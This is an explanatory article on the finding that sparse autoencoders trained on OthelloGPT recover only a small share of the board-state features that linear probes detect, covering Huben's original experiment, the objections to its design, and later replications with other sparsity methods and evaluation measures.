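# The finding that sparse autoencoders recover only 9 of 180 board-state features in OthelloGPT

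## OthelloGPT, linear probes and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that breaks the internal activity of another neural network into many simpler parts, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, use SAEs in the hope that each part will represent one thing a person can name. In early 2024, Robert Huben tried the method on OthelloGPT, a small model trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. Linear probes, which are simpler classifiers trained on labelled examples, could already read 180 facts about the board from the model's internal activity. Huben found individual parts of the SAE that matched 9 of these facts, and later raised the count to 33.

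### The game and the model

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Play begins with two discs of each colour on the four central squares. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, every move must flank at least one enemy disc, meaning that an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of enemy discs lies between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. All the flanked discs then flip to the mover's colour. A player who cannot flank any discs forfeits the turn.

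A disc can change colour many times in a game. *Rules and notation*, a chapter from an introduction to Othello, gives an opening in which Black plays f5 and flips the white disc on e5. White then plays f6, which turns e5 white again because it lies on the diagonal between f6 and the white disc on d4. A disc in a corner never flips, because the opponent can't have discs on opposite sides of it.

Some facts about a position are much easier than others to work out from a list of moves. A square outside the centre is empty unless someone has played there, but working out a disc's colour requires checking every later move that might have flipped it.

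Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) built OthelloGPT, described in *Emergent World Representations*, to test whether a network trained only to continue sequences would form an internal representation of whatever produced them. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games of random legal play. The input is a sequence of moves, each a token standing for one of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. It doesn't include the board, the rules or any information about which squares are adjacent. Because the training games were played without strategy, the model predicts well by spreading probability over the legal moves, whether or not those moves are good.

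The trained model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time on new games, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games cannot explain this low error rate. Li and colleagues trained another copy on games that never used one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of the game tree, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

OthelloGPT has eight layers. For each move in the transcript, it keeps a vector of 512 numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads the vector and adds its output to it, and a final step converts the resulting vector into predictions for the next move. Probes and SAEs both take these vectors as input.

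### Reading the board with linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that recovers a chosen fact from the activations of a finished network. For one square of the board it computes

p = softmax(Wx)

where x is the residual stream vector and W is a matrix that turns 512 numbers into three scores, one for each state the square can be in. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. A program replays each game to supply the true state of the square, and training adjusts W while OthelloGPT itself stays fixed. Each of the three scores measures how far x points along one particular direction in the 512-dimensional space.

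The probes are linear because a powerful enough nonlinear probe could extract the raw moves from the activations and compute the board state itself. Its success would then reveal little about the model. A linear probe is far less able to compute the board this way.

Li and colleagues first trained linear probes on OthelloGPT to label each square black, white or empty, but the error rate never fell below 20% at any layer. Linear probes on a network with random weights did only somewhat worse, with error rates of about 27% to 29%. A probe with one nonlinear hidden layer reduced the error on OthelloGPT to 1.7%, which showed that the model represents the board and suggested that it does so nonlinearly.

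That reading was wrong. In a 2023 blog post, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda described a neuron that responded to one arrangement of colours on odd moves and to the same arrangement with the colours swapped on even moves. The model predicts moves for both players, and this pattern made sense if the model records discs as "mine" or "theirs" relative to whoever moves next. Suppose a direction in the residual stream is positive when e5 holds a disc of the player to move and negative when it holds an opponent's disc. A positive value then means a black disc on Black's turn and a white disc on White's. A linear probe for disc colour uses the same weights on every turn, so it cannot correct for this reversal, while a nonlinear probe can combine the direction with the identity of the player to move.

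Linear probes became nearly perfect when the labels were changed to mine, theirs and empty. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested both sets of labels on Li and colleagues' model. Accuracy stayed at about 75% with the old labels but rose through the layers to a peak of 99.6% with the new ones. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer model and got almost the same results. Accuracy was about 75% at every layer with the old labels, and rose from 90.8% at the first layer to 99.5% at the last three with the new ones. The most recent measurement, by Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) in *From States to Dynamics*, gives 99.40%, 99.48% and 99.43% at layers 5, 6 and 7, which are the last three of eight layers numbered from zero.

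In what follows, each square has three board-state features: empty, mine and theirs. That makes 64 × 3 = 192 features, of which exactly 64 are true in any position. Huben's figure of 180 excludes the twelve features for the four central squares.

A probe's high accuracy doesn't show that OthelloGPT uses the board state, since a probe can also detect information that doesn't affect the model's predictions. Nanda and colleagues tested this by editing the model's representation of the board. To turn an opponent's disc into one of the mover's own, they added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at each layer, then counted errors in the model's top predictions against the moves legal on the altered board. Over 1,000 test cases, the model averaged 2.72 errors without the edit and 0.10 with it. Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time and found that the edits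 worked mainly in the middle layers. Edits seemed to do nothing in the last two layers, where their probes were close to peak accuracy, so the board state can evidently still be decoded from layers where the model no longer relies on it.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe finds only the features that researchers choose to look for, while an SAE trains without labels. The case for SAEs rests on superposition, the hypothesis that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions if it assigns them overlapping directions and uses only a few at once. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), which Huben co-wrote, starts from this hypothesis. If it is right, each activation vector is roughly a sum of a few directions from a long list, and an SAE is meant to recover that list.

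It works in two steps. The encoder turns the residual stream vector x into a longer vector z, and the decoder uses z to rebuild an approximation of x, written x̂:

z = ReLU(E(x − a) + b)

x̂ = Dz + a

E and D are matrices, a and b are vectors of constants, and training sets all four. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so every entry of z is zero or positive. Each entry is the activation of one latent, and each latent has its own column in D, which is a direction in the 512-dimensional space. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's activation and adds up the results. The set of directions is called the dictionary, and it usually contains more directions than the space has dimensions. The SAEs that Cao and colleagues compared on OthelloGPT have 8,192 latents for 512 dimensions.

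Training minimises the sum of two costs:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of all the latent activations multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher chooses. The directions in D must have a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

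Suppose there is only one latent, and an activation of 10 would rebuild the input exactly. With λ = 2, the loss is (10 − z)² + 2z, which is smallest at z = 9. With λ at 20 or more, the best value is zero and the latent stays off. The penalty switches off latents that would contribute little, as intended, but it also shrinks the ones that stay on. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) lists this shrinkage among the defects of the L1 penalty.

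Researchers want to keep L0, the average number of latents active per input, low. They use the L1 penalty instead because L0 is a count, which changes in whole-number jumps and gives gradient-based training no slope to follow. Raising λ generally lowers L0 but worsens the reconstruction, so researchers have to choose a trade-off between the two. In OthelloGPT, an SAE with one latent for each board-state feature would need 64 active latents to represent the board alone.

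The loss doesn't refer to Othello, so a latent for "e5 is empty" will appear only if it helps to reconstruct the activation vectors from few active latents.

One design choice that recurs in the experiments is whether to tie the weights of the encoder E and the decoder D. Cunningham and colleagues tie them, making the encoder the transpose of the decoder, so the same direction detects a feature and writes it back. This halves the memory the SAE needs, and they saw no loss of performance on residual stream data. Untied weights let the two directions differ, which can help when several dictionary directions are close together, because the encoder can tilt away from a neighbour that would otherwise activate the wrong latent.

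The other choice is how to enforce sparsity. Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed keeping the k largest activations and setting the rest to zero. Gao and colleagues applied this top-k rule to language models, in SAEs with up to 16 million latents. The rule removes the need for an L1 penalty, avoiding the shrinkage that the penalty causes, and lets the researcher set L0 directly by choosing k. In their tests, top-k SAEs also reconstructed activations more accurately than ReLU SAEs with the same number of active latents.

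### Scoring a latent as a classifier

One can test whether a latent matches a board-state feature by checking how well its activation separates positions where the feature is present from positions where it is absent. The experiments measure this separation in two ways.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose a latent has activations of 6, 4 and 1 in three positions where e3 is empty, and 2, 0, 0 and 0 in four positions where it is occupied. These cases form 12 pairs of one true and one false case. The true case scores higher in every pair except the one comparing 1 with 2, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

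Computing an F1 score requires a threshold above which the latent counts as on. Precision is the share of positions where the latent is on that also have the feature, recall is the share of positions with the feature where the latent is on, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). With the threshold at zero, the same latent is on in four positions, including all three that have the feature, so precision is 0.75, recall is 1 and F1 is about 0.86.

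AUROC and F1 can disagree sharply when a fact is rarely true. Suppose a fact is true in 10 of 1,000 positions, and a latent activates at the same strength in all 10 and in 50 of the others. The latent's AUROC is about 0.97, but its F1 is only 0.29 because the fact is true in just one in six of the positions where it activates. Huben counted latents by AUROC, while *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) based its two measures, coverage and board reconstruction, on F1, so results from one can't be converted directly into results from the other.

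### Why OthelloGPT is a test of sparse autoencoders

For an ordinary language model, nobody has a list of the features an SAE should find. Karvonen and colleagues call this the main obstacle to measuring progress, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still describes it as a critical challenge. Researchers can measure how well an SAE reconstructs activations and how sparse it is, or judge whether its latents look meaningful, but none of these methods shows which features it missed. Gao and colleagues tried to address this with 61 classification tasks that they thought a good SAE should have latents for, but acknowledged that this approach relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

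Synthetic data is one way to test SAEs against known features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates artificial activations from 16,384 features, all of them known, but no trained model produced those activations. OthelloGPT is a middle case because it is a real transformer that learned its own representation, but the list of board-state features existed before anyone trained an SAE on it.

The list of 192 features is incomplete and reflects what people find natural about the game. Nanda and colleagues found, for instance, that a linear probe can also read which discs the latest move flipped, which is not on the list. A latent that matches nothing on the list may therefore still track something real. A board-state feature with no matching latent is easier to interpret, because linear probes can read it from the activations.

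## The original experiment and its count of 9 in 180

Huben published the experiment on his personal blog, *From AI to ZI*, on 5 March 2024 under the title *Sparse Autoencoders find only 9/180 board state features in OthelloGPT*. He also posted it as robert aizi on a discussion forum, where other people who trained SAEs commented on it. Huben had helped develop the method he was testing. He used the design from a paper by Cunningham and colleagues, one of the papers that introduced SAEs for language models, and its 2024 conference version lists him as first author.

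### The model and its probes

Huben didn't have a copy of Li and colleagues' OthelloGPT, so he trained his own. It had the same architecture, with about 25 million parameters, but he trained it on 640,000 games, each seen twice, while Li and colleagues had used 20 million. His model made illegal predictions 5% of the time, compared with 0.01% for theirs. He attributed the difference to the shorter training, because the error rate fell along a steady curve that would have reached 0.01% with a few more orders of magnitude of data.

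He then trained one linear probe for each of the 64 squares on 100,000 labelled games. The probes read the residual stream after layer 6. He used only turns 4 to 55, because the probes were more accurate in the middle of a game. They mislabelled squares 10% of the time, compared with 0.5% for Hazineh and colleagues' best probes. An error rate of 10% is still far better than chance, and Huben took it as enough to show that his model represented the board linearly.

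A probe produces three scores for each square, whereas a latent has a single activation. To compare them, Huben turned the three scores into one number for each class. If a is the score of the class in question and b and c are the scores of the other two, the number is

a − 0.5(b + c)

This is how far the probe's score for the class exceeds the average of its scores for the other two. The softmax function depends only on the differences between scores, so the raw score a would not be enough. Scores of 5, 3 and 1 give the same probabilities as scores of 15, 13 and 11, and the formula gives 3 for the first class in both cases. The margin also corresponds to a single direction in the 512-dimensional space. Huben called this a rectified direction and later compared it with the directions of the latents.

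Of the 192 rectified directions, 180 classified their feature with an AUROC above 0.9. The other 12 all belonged to the four central squares, and Huben suggested that the model might handle these differently because they hold discs from the start of the game. Four of the 12 could not have passed, because a central square is never empty and so there were no positive cases to rank. Huben used the same threshold for the latents and called it "semi-arbitrary". The 180 are therefore the features that a probe trained with labels could classify to that standard from the same layer of the same model. They consist of 60 features for whether a square is empty and 120 for whose disc is on it.

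### Training the autoencoder

The SAE had 1,024 latents, twice the number of dimensions in the residual stream. Its weights were tied, and it had a bias in the encoder but none in the decoder. Huben trained it on layer 6 and turns 4 to 55, the same layer and turns he had used for the probes. He used 100,000 games, or about 5.2 million activation vectors at 52 positions a game, passing through the data four times.

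He set the L1 coefficient to 0.077 after trying a range of values to minimize the sum of unexplained variance and latent activity. His choice was limited because training collapsed outside a narrow range. On test games, about 122 latents (12% of the total) were active at a time, and the SAE left 17% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Only 0.2% of the latents were dead.

### Nine latents for empty squares

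Nine latents reached an AUROC above 0.9, and all nine distinguished an empty square from a filled one. For instance, latent 395 tracked whether square 43 in Huben's numbering was empty. The SAE therefore matched 9 of the 60 features for empty squares and none of the 120 for disc ownership.

The best latent for ownership, number 525, had an AUROC of 0.86 for a corner square. The best latent for a non-corner square, number 688, had an AUROC of 0.828, which means it ranks a false case above a true one in roughly one pair out of six. These latents carry information about the disc, but every probe in the comparison did better.

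Huben observed that the features with good classifiers were the ones that take the least computation, since flips don't change whether a square is empty or who owns a corner disc.

The difficulty of the computation can't be the whole explanation, as Huben partly recognised. A latent's input is the residual stream, not the moves, so it doesn't have to compute the flips. OthelloGPT has already done that by layer 6, well enough for a linear probe to recover the result. If the SAE tends to learn the features that are easier to compute, the way the model stores them must make them more useful for reconstruction. Huben suggested that they might be more prominent in the residual stream or in the training games, but he hadn't tested either idea.

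### Ten random seeds

A single training run might have missed features by chance, so Huben trained the SAE ten times on the same games, changing only the initial weights and the order of the data, and checked which squares had a latent with an AUROC above 0.9 in each run.

The successes repeatedly fell in the same parts of the board. Most were in the inner ring, the 12 squares around the central four, and others were in the corners. Some of the corner latents, and no others in any run, distinguished the mover's discs from the opponent's with an AUROC above 0.9. The headline count therefore lacks ownership features partly because of which run Huben counted, although the exceptions were all in the corners, where discs never flip.

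Huben thought the inner ring might stand out because its squares are playable from the beginning of the game and affect which other moves are legal. All four possible opening moves are in this ring. Whatever the cause, the pattern makes chance an unlikely explanation for the low count, because ten random starts would have scattered the successes across the board if each feature were equally easy to learn.

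### Legal moves and empty squares

Huben found latents that scored well as detectors of a legal move on a particular square, but when he plotted their activations, several turned out to detect empty squares. The SAE might be expected to have latents for legal moves rather than board-state features, because OthelloGPT's task is to predict legal moves, and 60 of the SAE's 1,024 latents would cover every possible move.

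A move can be legal only on an empty square, so a latent that detects emptiness also partly predicts legality. Suppose a square is empty in 500 of 1,000 positions, and a move there is legal in 300 of those. A latent that activates equally whenever the square is empty carries no information about flanking. It still has an AUROC of about 0.86 for legality, because it ranks the 300 legal cases above the 500 filled ones and ties only with the 200 empty but illegal ones. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a latent represents legality, unless the latent also separates legal from illegal moves on empty squares.

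### Comparing directions

Besides using AUROC to measure how latents behave, Huben compared their directions with those of the probes. For each of the 192 rectified probe directions, he found the latent whose direction had the highest cosine similarity to it. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

The latents came fairly close to the probe directions but didn't match them. Huben didn't see this as a problem, because he held that a similarity of 0.6 is enough, in theory and in practice, for a latent to be a nearly perfect classifier. That similarity is high for a 512-dimensional space, where the closest of 1,024 random directions to any given direction would typically have a similarity of only about 0.14.

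Yet some of the latents that were close to a probe direction were poor classifiers. When two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, only 36% of the squared length of one lies along the other. The remaining 64% is perpendicular to it, and if other features vary strongly along that part, they will switch the latent on and off regardless of the square's state. A latent with a similarity of 0.6 can therefore classify the square well only when this interference is small.

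### A latent for a line of discs

While looking at these poor classifiers, Huben found a latent whose activations formed two clear groups that didn't correspond to empty, mine or theirs for any square. In the positions where it was most active, he saw that the five squares in a vertical line from F2 to F6 all held white discs. The latent was also partly active, at a value of 12, in a position where the white discs ran from E2 to E6, which Huben called an "extremely understandable" near miss.

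The count of 9 excludes a latent like this, because a line of discs isn't on the list of board-state features. However, the latent can't simply be a detector for F2 to F6, because the two lines have no square in common, and the most active positions don't show what it responds to at lower activations. Huben said he had been unable to analyse the vast majority of the latents. Boards are harder to read by eye than text, and in most cases he could only write a program to test one guess at a time.

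### Huben's claim and its revision

Huben concluded that SAEs find interpretable features, as earlier work had claimed, but that existing SAEs could not "fully" interpret a language model. He described the report as the first to show an SAE failing to find a concrete set of interesting and interpretable features.

The introduction originally made a broader claim, in bold type, that the result demonstrated that current SAE techniques "may fail to find" most of a language model's interesting and interpretable features. Joseph Bloom, who had also trained SAEs on OthelloGPT, objected that this was overclaiming. He thought nobody understood OthelloGPT well enough to say that the SAE had failed rather than found something other than what Huben expected, and that the squares of the board might not be the units the model works with.

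Huben replied that he had meant to stress the word "may", and that he offered the result as a single demonstration. On 7 March, two days after publication, he reworded the claim to say that even if people can interpret a model through features they understand, an SAE "might not find a significant number of those features". He also raised the headline count to 33, after commenters' suggestions led him to try earlier layers and untied weights.

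In the discussion, Huben described his aim as a proof by example. He wanted to show that an SAE can find interpretable latents in a model yet fail to find a set of features that the model contains and people understand. One case is enough to show this if the SAE is representative of the method. The original wording suggested that the result generalised from one small model to language models at large, which a single case cannot support.

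### Objections to the design

The other comments were mainly about whether this SAE was a fair example. One concerned the base model, whose error rate was 500 times that of Li and colleagues' model. A half-trained network might not store the board cleanly enough for an SAE to pick it out. Huben agreed that sharper features should be easier to find, but replied that his model was good enough for linear probes, and that it would be worth knowing if SAEs needed a better one. He also wondered whether ordinary language models are trained well enough to meet that standard. His reply is sound as a comparison of probes and SAEs, because both used the same activations. It doesn't show that the count would stay low on a better model, and Huben named repeating the experiment on Li and colleagues' model as the obvious next step.

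The SAE may have been undertrained. Huben chose the L1 coefficient using one-epoch runs, and the final four-epoch run achieved a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than any of them. One commenter took this large gain as a sign that training had stopped too early, and suggested using 10 or 100 times as much data. Huben added more data to his list of things to try. Another suggestion was ghost gradients, a technique for reviving latents that have stopped activating, but Huben expected little benefit because almost none of his latents were dead.

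Bloom suspected that 122 active latents might be too many, because SAEs get their interpretability from sparsity. Huben had deliberately accepted that number to leave room for the 64 latents that would describe the board and some for whatever else the model represents. That is a sound reason, but it leaves open what a different density would have produced, and Huben agreed that other densities were worth trying.

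Bloom was more worried about the tied weights and the missing decoder bias. Without a bias, the decoder has no constant term for the average activation vector, so the latents have to reconstruct that average as well as the differences between positions. Huben conceded that the design might be at fault and started training an untied SAE the same day. It found slightly more good classifiers, mainly in layers 2 to 4, but still missed the squares between the inner ring and the edge of the board.

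Bloom also asked how well OthelloGPT predicts moves when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations, and Huben said he hadn't tested this. Bloom proposed starting with positions where the model's predictions are effectively perfect and checking whether they stay perfect after the replacement. The figure of 17% unexplained variance can't replace this test, because it doesn't measure which information is missing. Huben's count is compatible with either result. If the reconstruction had lost the information about who owns each disc, the predictions would probably get worse, and the low count would reflect a poor SAE. If the predictions stayed accurate, the ownership information they depend on would have to be present in the latents but spread across several of them.

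## Repeat experiments with other layers, models, training methods and measures

### The same count at other layers and on a better model

In his first follow-up, Huben trained the SAE on other layers of the same model. He kept his original criterion for a good classifier, an AUROC above 0.9. Layers 2 and 3 produced the most good classifiers, with up to 30 at layer 3. Untying the encoder and decoder weights raised the best count to 33 of 180, or 18%.

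At layer 3, all but one of the extra classifiers detected the state of a square in the inner ring or on the edge. The SAE had only one good classifier for the 20 squares in between, which account for 60 of the 180 features.

Andy Arditi and other participants in a research training stream run by Neel Nanda had meanwhile trained SAEs on layer 6 of Li and colleagues' OthelloGPT, which makes far fewer illegal predictions than Huben's model. They tried various dictionary sizes and L1 penalties, and described their results as "extremely similar" to Huben's. This weakens the objection that the count was low because Huben had trained his base model too little. It doesn't rule the objection out, because the group gave no count, having decided that Huben's report made their own write-up unnecessary, and "extremely similar" could describe 15 good classifiers as well as 9.

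Another researcher in the same discussion was training SAEs with 512 to 1,024 latents on Li and colleagues' model. Latents for a single square were rare in the later layers there too. They were more common in the middle layers, where some detected squares outside the inner ring. Later layers more often had latents for a combination of a few neighbouring squares.

### Other ways of enforcing sparsity

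Andrew Quaisley suspected that the L1 penalty was responsible for the low count, because it shrinks activations and is only a stand-in for the number of active latents. In 2024 he reused Huben's model and code but changed how the SAE enforces sparsity. He kept everything else the same, training the SAEs on layer 3 activations from 100,000 games for four epochs, with untied weights and a bias in both the encoder and the decoder. The table gives the highest count he found with each method.

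| Method | How it limits the active latents | Good classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | It doesn't | 1 |
| L1 | Penalty on the sum of activations | 29 |
| Smoothed L0 | Penalty on a smooth approximation to the number of active latents | 38 |
| Freshman's dream | Penalty on (Σz)²/Σz², which equals the number of active latents when all are equally strong | 21 |
| Without-top-k | Penalty on everything outside the k largest activations | 28 |
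| Top-k | Keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero | 34 |
| Leaky top-k | Keeps the k largest activations and scales the rest down to small values | 45 |
| Dimension reduction | Like leaky top-k, but chooses k separately for each input | 43 |

The SAE trained without a sparsity penalty produced only one good classifier, so in this setup latents correspond to individual squares only when training encourages sparsity. Leaky top-k did best, but it recovered only 45 of the 180 features that probes could detect.

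Quaisley considered the ranking tentative. He chose settings partly by guesswork, usually trained 8 to 16 SAEs at a time, and counted classifiers only for those with promising sparsity and reconstruction. For the L1 baseline, he didn't search for settings but reused the coefficient of 0.077 from Huben's original experiment, which may have lowered its count. Huben's best L1 run found 33 classifiers, four more than Quaisley's, so differences of that size between methods mean little. Leaky top-k's lead of 16 classifiers over Quaisley's L1 run and 12 over Huben's is harder to attribute to chance.

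Neither sparsity nor reconstruction error reliably predicted how many good classifiers an SAE found. In the best smoothed-L0 SAE, 32.6% of latents had an activation above 1 on an average input, and 7.9% of the variance was unexplained. The best dimension-reduction SAE was far sparser, with 3.8% of latents above 0.01, and left 18.5% of the variance unexplained, yet it found five more good classifiers. Dead latents may explain some of the difference between the plain and leaky top-k rules. In the best plain top-k SAE, 15.1% of latents never activated, while the leaky top-k SAEs had no dead latents.

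### Coverage and board reconstruction

Karvonen and colleagues used a different measure and trained more than 500 SAEs on the sixth layer of Li and colleagues' OthelloGPT, and more than 500 on a chess model with the same architecture. Each SAE had 4,096 or 8,192 latents and was trained on 300 million activation vectors, both far more than in Huben's experiment.

Both of their measures start by turning each latent into a yes-or-no classifier. Latent i is on for an input x if

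zᵢ(x) > t · mᵢ

where mᵢ is the latent's largest recorded activation and t is a threshold between 0 and 0.9. Coverage takes the F1 score of the best latent for each board-state feature and averages these scores:

coverage = (1/N) Σ maxᵢ,ₜ F1(i, t, g)

The sum runs over the N features g. A coverage of 1 would mean that every feature had its own latent that classified it perfectly.

Board reconstruction uses all the latents together. On 1,000 games, Karvonen and colleagues label each latent with every feature that holds in at least 95% of the positions where the latent is on. On another 1,000 games, they predict that a feature is true whenever any latent with that label is on. Then they compare the predicted boards with the real ones:

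reconstruction = (1/M) Σ maxₜ F1(predicted board, true board)

The sum runs over the M test positions. A label requires high precision but not high recall. Suppose a latent is on in a fifth of the positions where e3 holds the mover's disc, and in no others. Its F1 is 0.33, so it adds little to coverage, but it can still help to rebuild the board if other latents are on in the rest of those positions.

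Karvonen explained this choice in a blog post, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*. Huben had looked for latents with high precision and high recall for one square, and found 33. Karvonen thought that a model might instead store meaningful patterns of pieces, as chess experts seem to, since they remember realistic positions very well but not random ones.

| Method | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction |
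|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on the trained model | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| SAE on an untrained model | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probes | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

These are the best scores for each method, so the coverage and reconstruction figures in a row may come from different SAEs. On Othello, the latents together recover the board nearly as well as probes do, but single latents match single features much less well. Chess shows the same pattern, though reconstruction falls somewhat further short of the probes, so the gap between single latents and all the latents together isn't specific to a game where discs flip.

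The untrained models have the same architecture but random weights, and their scores set a floor. Reconstruction has a floor near zero. Coverage doesn't, because a latent that is always on already gets a respectable F1. If a feature is true in a share p of positions, the latent's precision is p and its recall is 1, which gives

F1 = 2p/(1 + p)

Averaged over a game, about half the squares hold discs, split about equally between the players, so p is about 0.25 for a typical "mine" or "theirs" feature. The always-on latent therefore scores 0.4, though it carries no information about the board. It contributes nothing to reconstruction because its precision of 0.25 is far below the 0.95 that a label requires.

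Karvonen and colleagues raised coverage with p-annealing, a training method that begins with the L1 penalty and gradually replaces it with Σzᵖ, lowering p from 1 to 0.2 so that the penalty comes closer to counting active latents. Coverage was higher than for SAEs trained with a constant L1 penalty and about the same as for gated SAEs, which separate the choice of which latents are active from the estimate of how strongly. SAEs with 8,192 latents also scored higher than those with 4,096 on the new measures, although the two sizes looked equally good on sparsity and on how well the model predicted moves from the reconstruction.

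The effect of depth depends on the measure. Huben found more good classifiers in the early layers than in later ones. Karvonen measured how well SAEs rebuilt the board at each layer, and his scores followed the same trend as linear probe accuracy, which rises through most of the network. He had tuned the SAE settings for layer 6 and thought they were probably not ideal for other layers, so the early layers may look weaker than they are. Even so, a layer can have few latents for single squares and still yield a good reconstruction of the whole board.

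### A ceiling on the coverage score

In the 2024 results, an SAE on an untrained model scored 0.27 for coverage, well below the floor of 0.4 that a single always-on latent should reach. Cao and colleagues found a detail in the scoring code that would account for the low score. The code ignores empty squares, as Karvonen and colleagues intended, which leaves 64 × 2 = 128 features, but it divides the total by 192. Even a perfect SAE could therefore score only 128/192, or 0.667.

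Cao and colleagues swept over SAE settings and found that coverage reached at most about 0.5. They left their scores uncorrected to keep them comparable with the 2024 scores.

The paper by Karvonen and colleagues defines coverage over 128 Othello features and doesn't mention dividing by 192, which would cap scores at 0.667. The SAE scores probably came from that calculation, but the probes' 0.99 can't have. Multiplying the always-on score of 0.4 by 0.667 gives 0.27, exactly the figure for the untrained model. Cao and colleagues' sweep, which included SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues had released, also suggests that the SAE scores were divided by 192. If the best 2024 score had been a true average over 128 features, the same SAE would have scored only about 0.35 under the later scoring.

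On that assumption, the best SAE's coverage would be 0.52/0.667, or about 0.78, and the untrained model's would be about 0.4. The gap between the best SAE and the probes would be 0.21, less than half the 0.47 in the published table. These rescaled values are calculated here, and neither paper reports them.

Coverage averages the F1 of each feature's best latent, so a coverage of 0.78 does not mean that the SAE found 78% of the features. Every feature could have a best latent with an F1 of 0.78, or 63% of the features could have a perfect latent while the rest have nothing better than one that is always on. Huben's count would distinguish these cases, but it uses AUROC and a cut-off, and it covers a different set of features. All nine of his original good classifiers detected empty squares, so they would have added nothing to coverage. Comparing 33 of 180 with 0.78 therefore can't show how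 much progress was made. Running Huben's count on the SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues released would show how much of the difference is due to the measure.

Cao and colleagues mainly studied how to detect illegal moves, but they also compared eight SAE designs on the sixth layer of Li and colleagues' model, all with 8,192 latents. They included the standard, gated, p-annealed and top-k designs, a version of top-k that limits the total number of active latents across a batch of inputs, and two designs that activate latents by how close the input is to a learned prototype. With default settings, L0 ranged from 32.5 to 1,808, which would have made the designs hard to compare. Cao and colleagues therefore averaged the L0 values of the best-scoring SAE of each design, which gave about 219, and chose the SAE of each design with the L0 closest to that average.

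The chosen SAEs had similar sparsity, with between 184 and 260 active latents, but their board reconstruction scores ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. At similar sparsity, then, the choice of SAE makes a large difference to how much of the board the labelled latents recover. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SAE design, because Karvonen and colleagues trained five of the SAEs on raw activations, while Cao and colleagues trained the other three on standardised activations.

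The best-scoring SAEs had more active latents than Huben's 122, which bears on the worry that 122 was too many for interpretable features. However, their dictionary was eight times the size of Huben's, and the ranking that selected them combined coverage and reconstruction with two measures of fidelity that generally favour denser SAEs.

### Studies that asked something else

Several groups have applied SAEs to OthelloGPT without counting how many board-state features have their own latent. An MIT student project from 2023, *Studying the benefits and limitations of sparse auto-encoders for compositional reasoning tasks*, trained SAEs on Li and colleagues' model before Huben's report appeared. The SAEs' reconstruction errors were several times higher than for Pythia-70m, a small language model, at the same dictionary size and L1 coefficient. This is weak evidence that Othello is harder for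 SAEs, because the raw error also depends on how large a model's activations are. The students found many latents they couldn't interpret, and one that was active almost only when the next move fell in a small area near the bottom of the board.

He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, used SAEs to trace computations through OthelloGPT. In a comment on Huben's report, Joseph Bloom wrote that, as he understood it, they had found latents for every type of feature that probes had detected, but had not measured what proportion of the probes' directions they recovered. They could have found an example of each type and still missed most of the squares.

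Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, were more favourable to SAEs, concluding that they give clearer and better separated features than linear probes. They trained SAEs on each layer of their own OthelloGPT with ten random seeds, took the top 50 latents with an AUROC above 0.7 for each seed, and mapped the squares these latents detected. Corners and edges stood out at layer 1, and central squares became more prominent at layers 2 and 4.

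Their threshold is much looser than Huben's and would include the ownership latents that fell short of his. The SAE maps show which squares the selected latents classify, while the probe maps show how many of OthelloGPT's own neurons have weights similar to the probe's direction for each square. A more scattered probe map therefore doesn't imply that the probe missed anything.

Du and colleagues also looked for latents that detect a stable disc, meaning one that can't flip for the rest of the game. These were most common in layers 2 to 4, close to the layers where Huben found his highest counts. Stability isn't among the 192 board-state features, so Huben's count would not include such latents. But a corner disc is always stable, so a latent for an occupied corner would appear to detect stability there. The results also varied between seeds, and Du and colleagues acknowledged that the latents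 might track edge and corner patterns instead of stability.

In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) asked the reverse question, how many latents have a simple description. Zhang trained a six-layer transformer on a 6×6 board, then SAEs with 8,192 latents on each layer. The SAEs were trained to optimise the transformer's predictions from the reconstructed activations, with a sparsity penalty, rather than to minimise reconstruction error. With these reconstructions, legal-move accuracy stayed within 0.33 percentage points of the original 99.62%.

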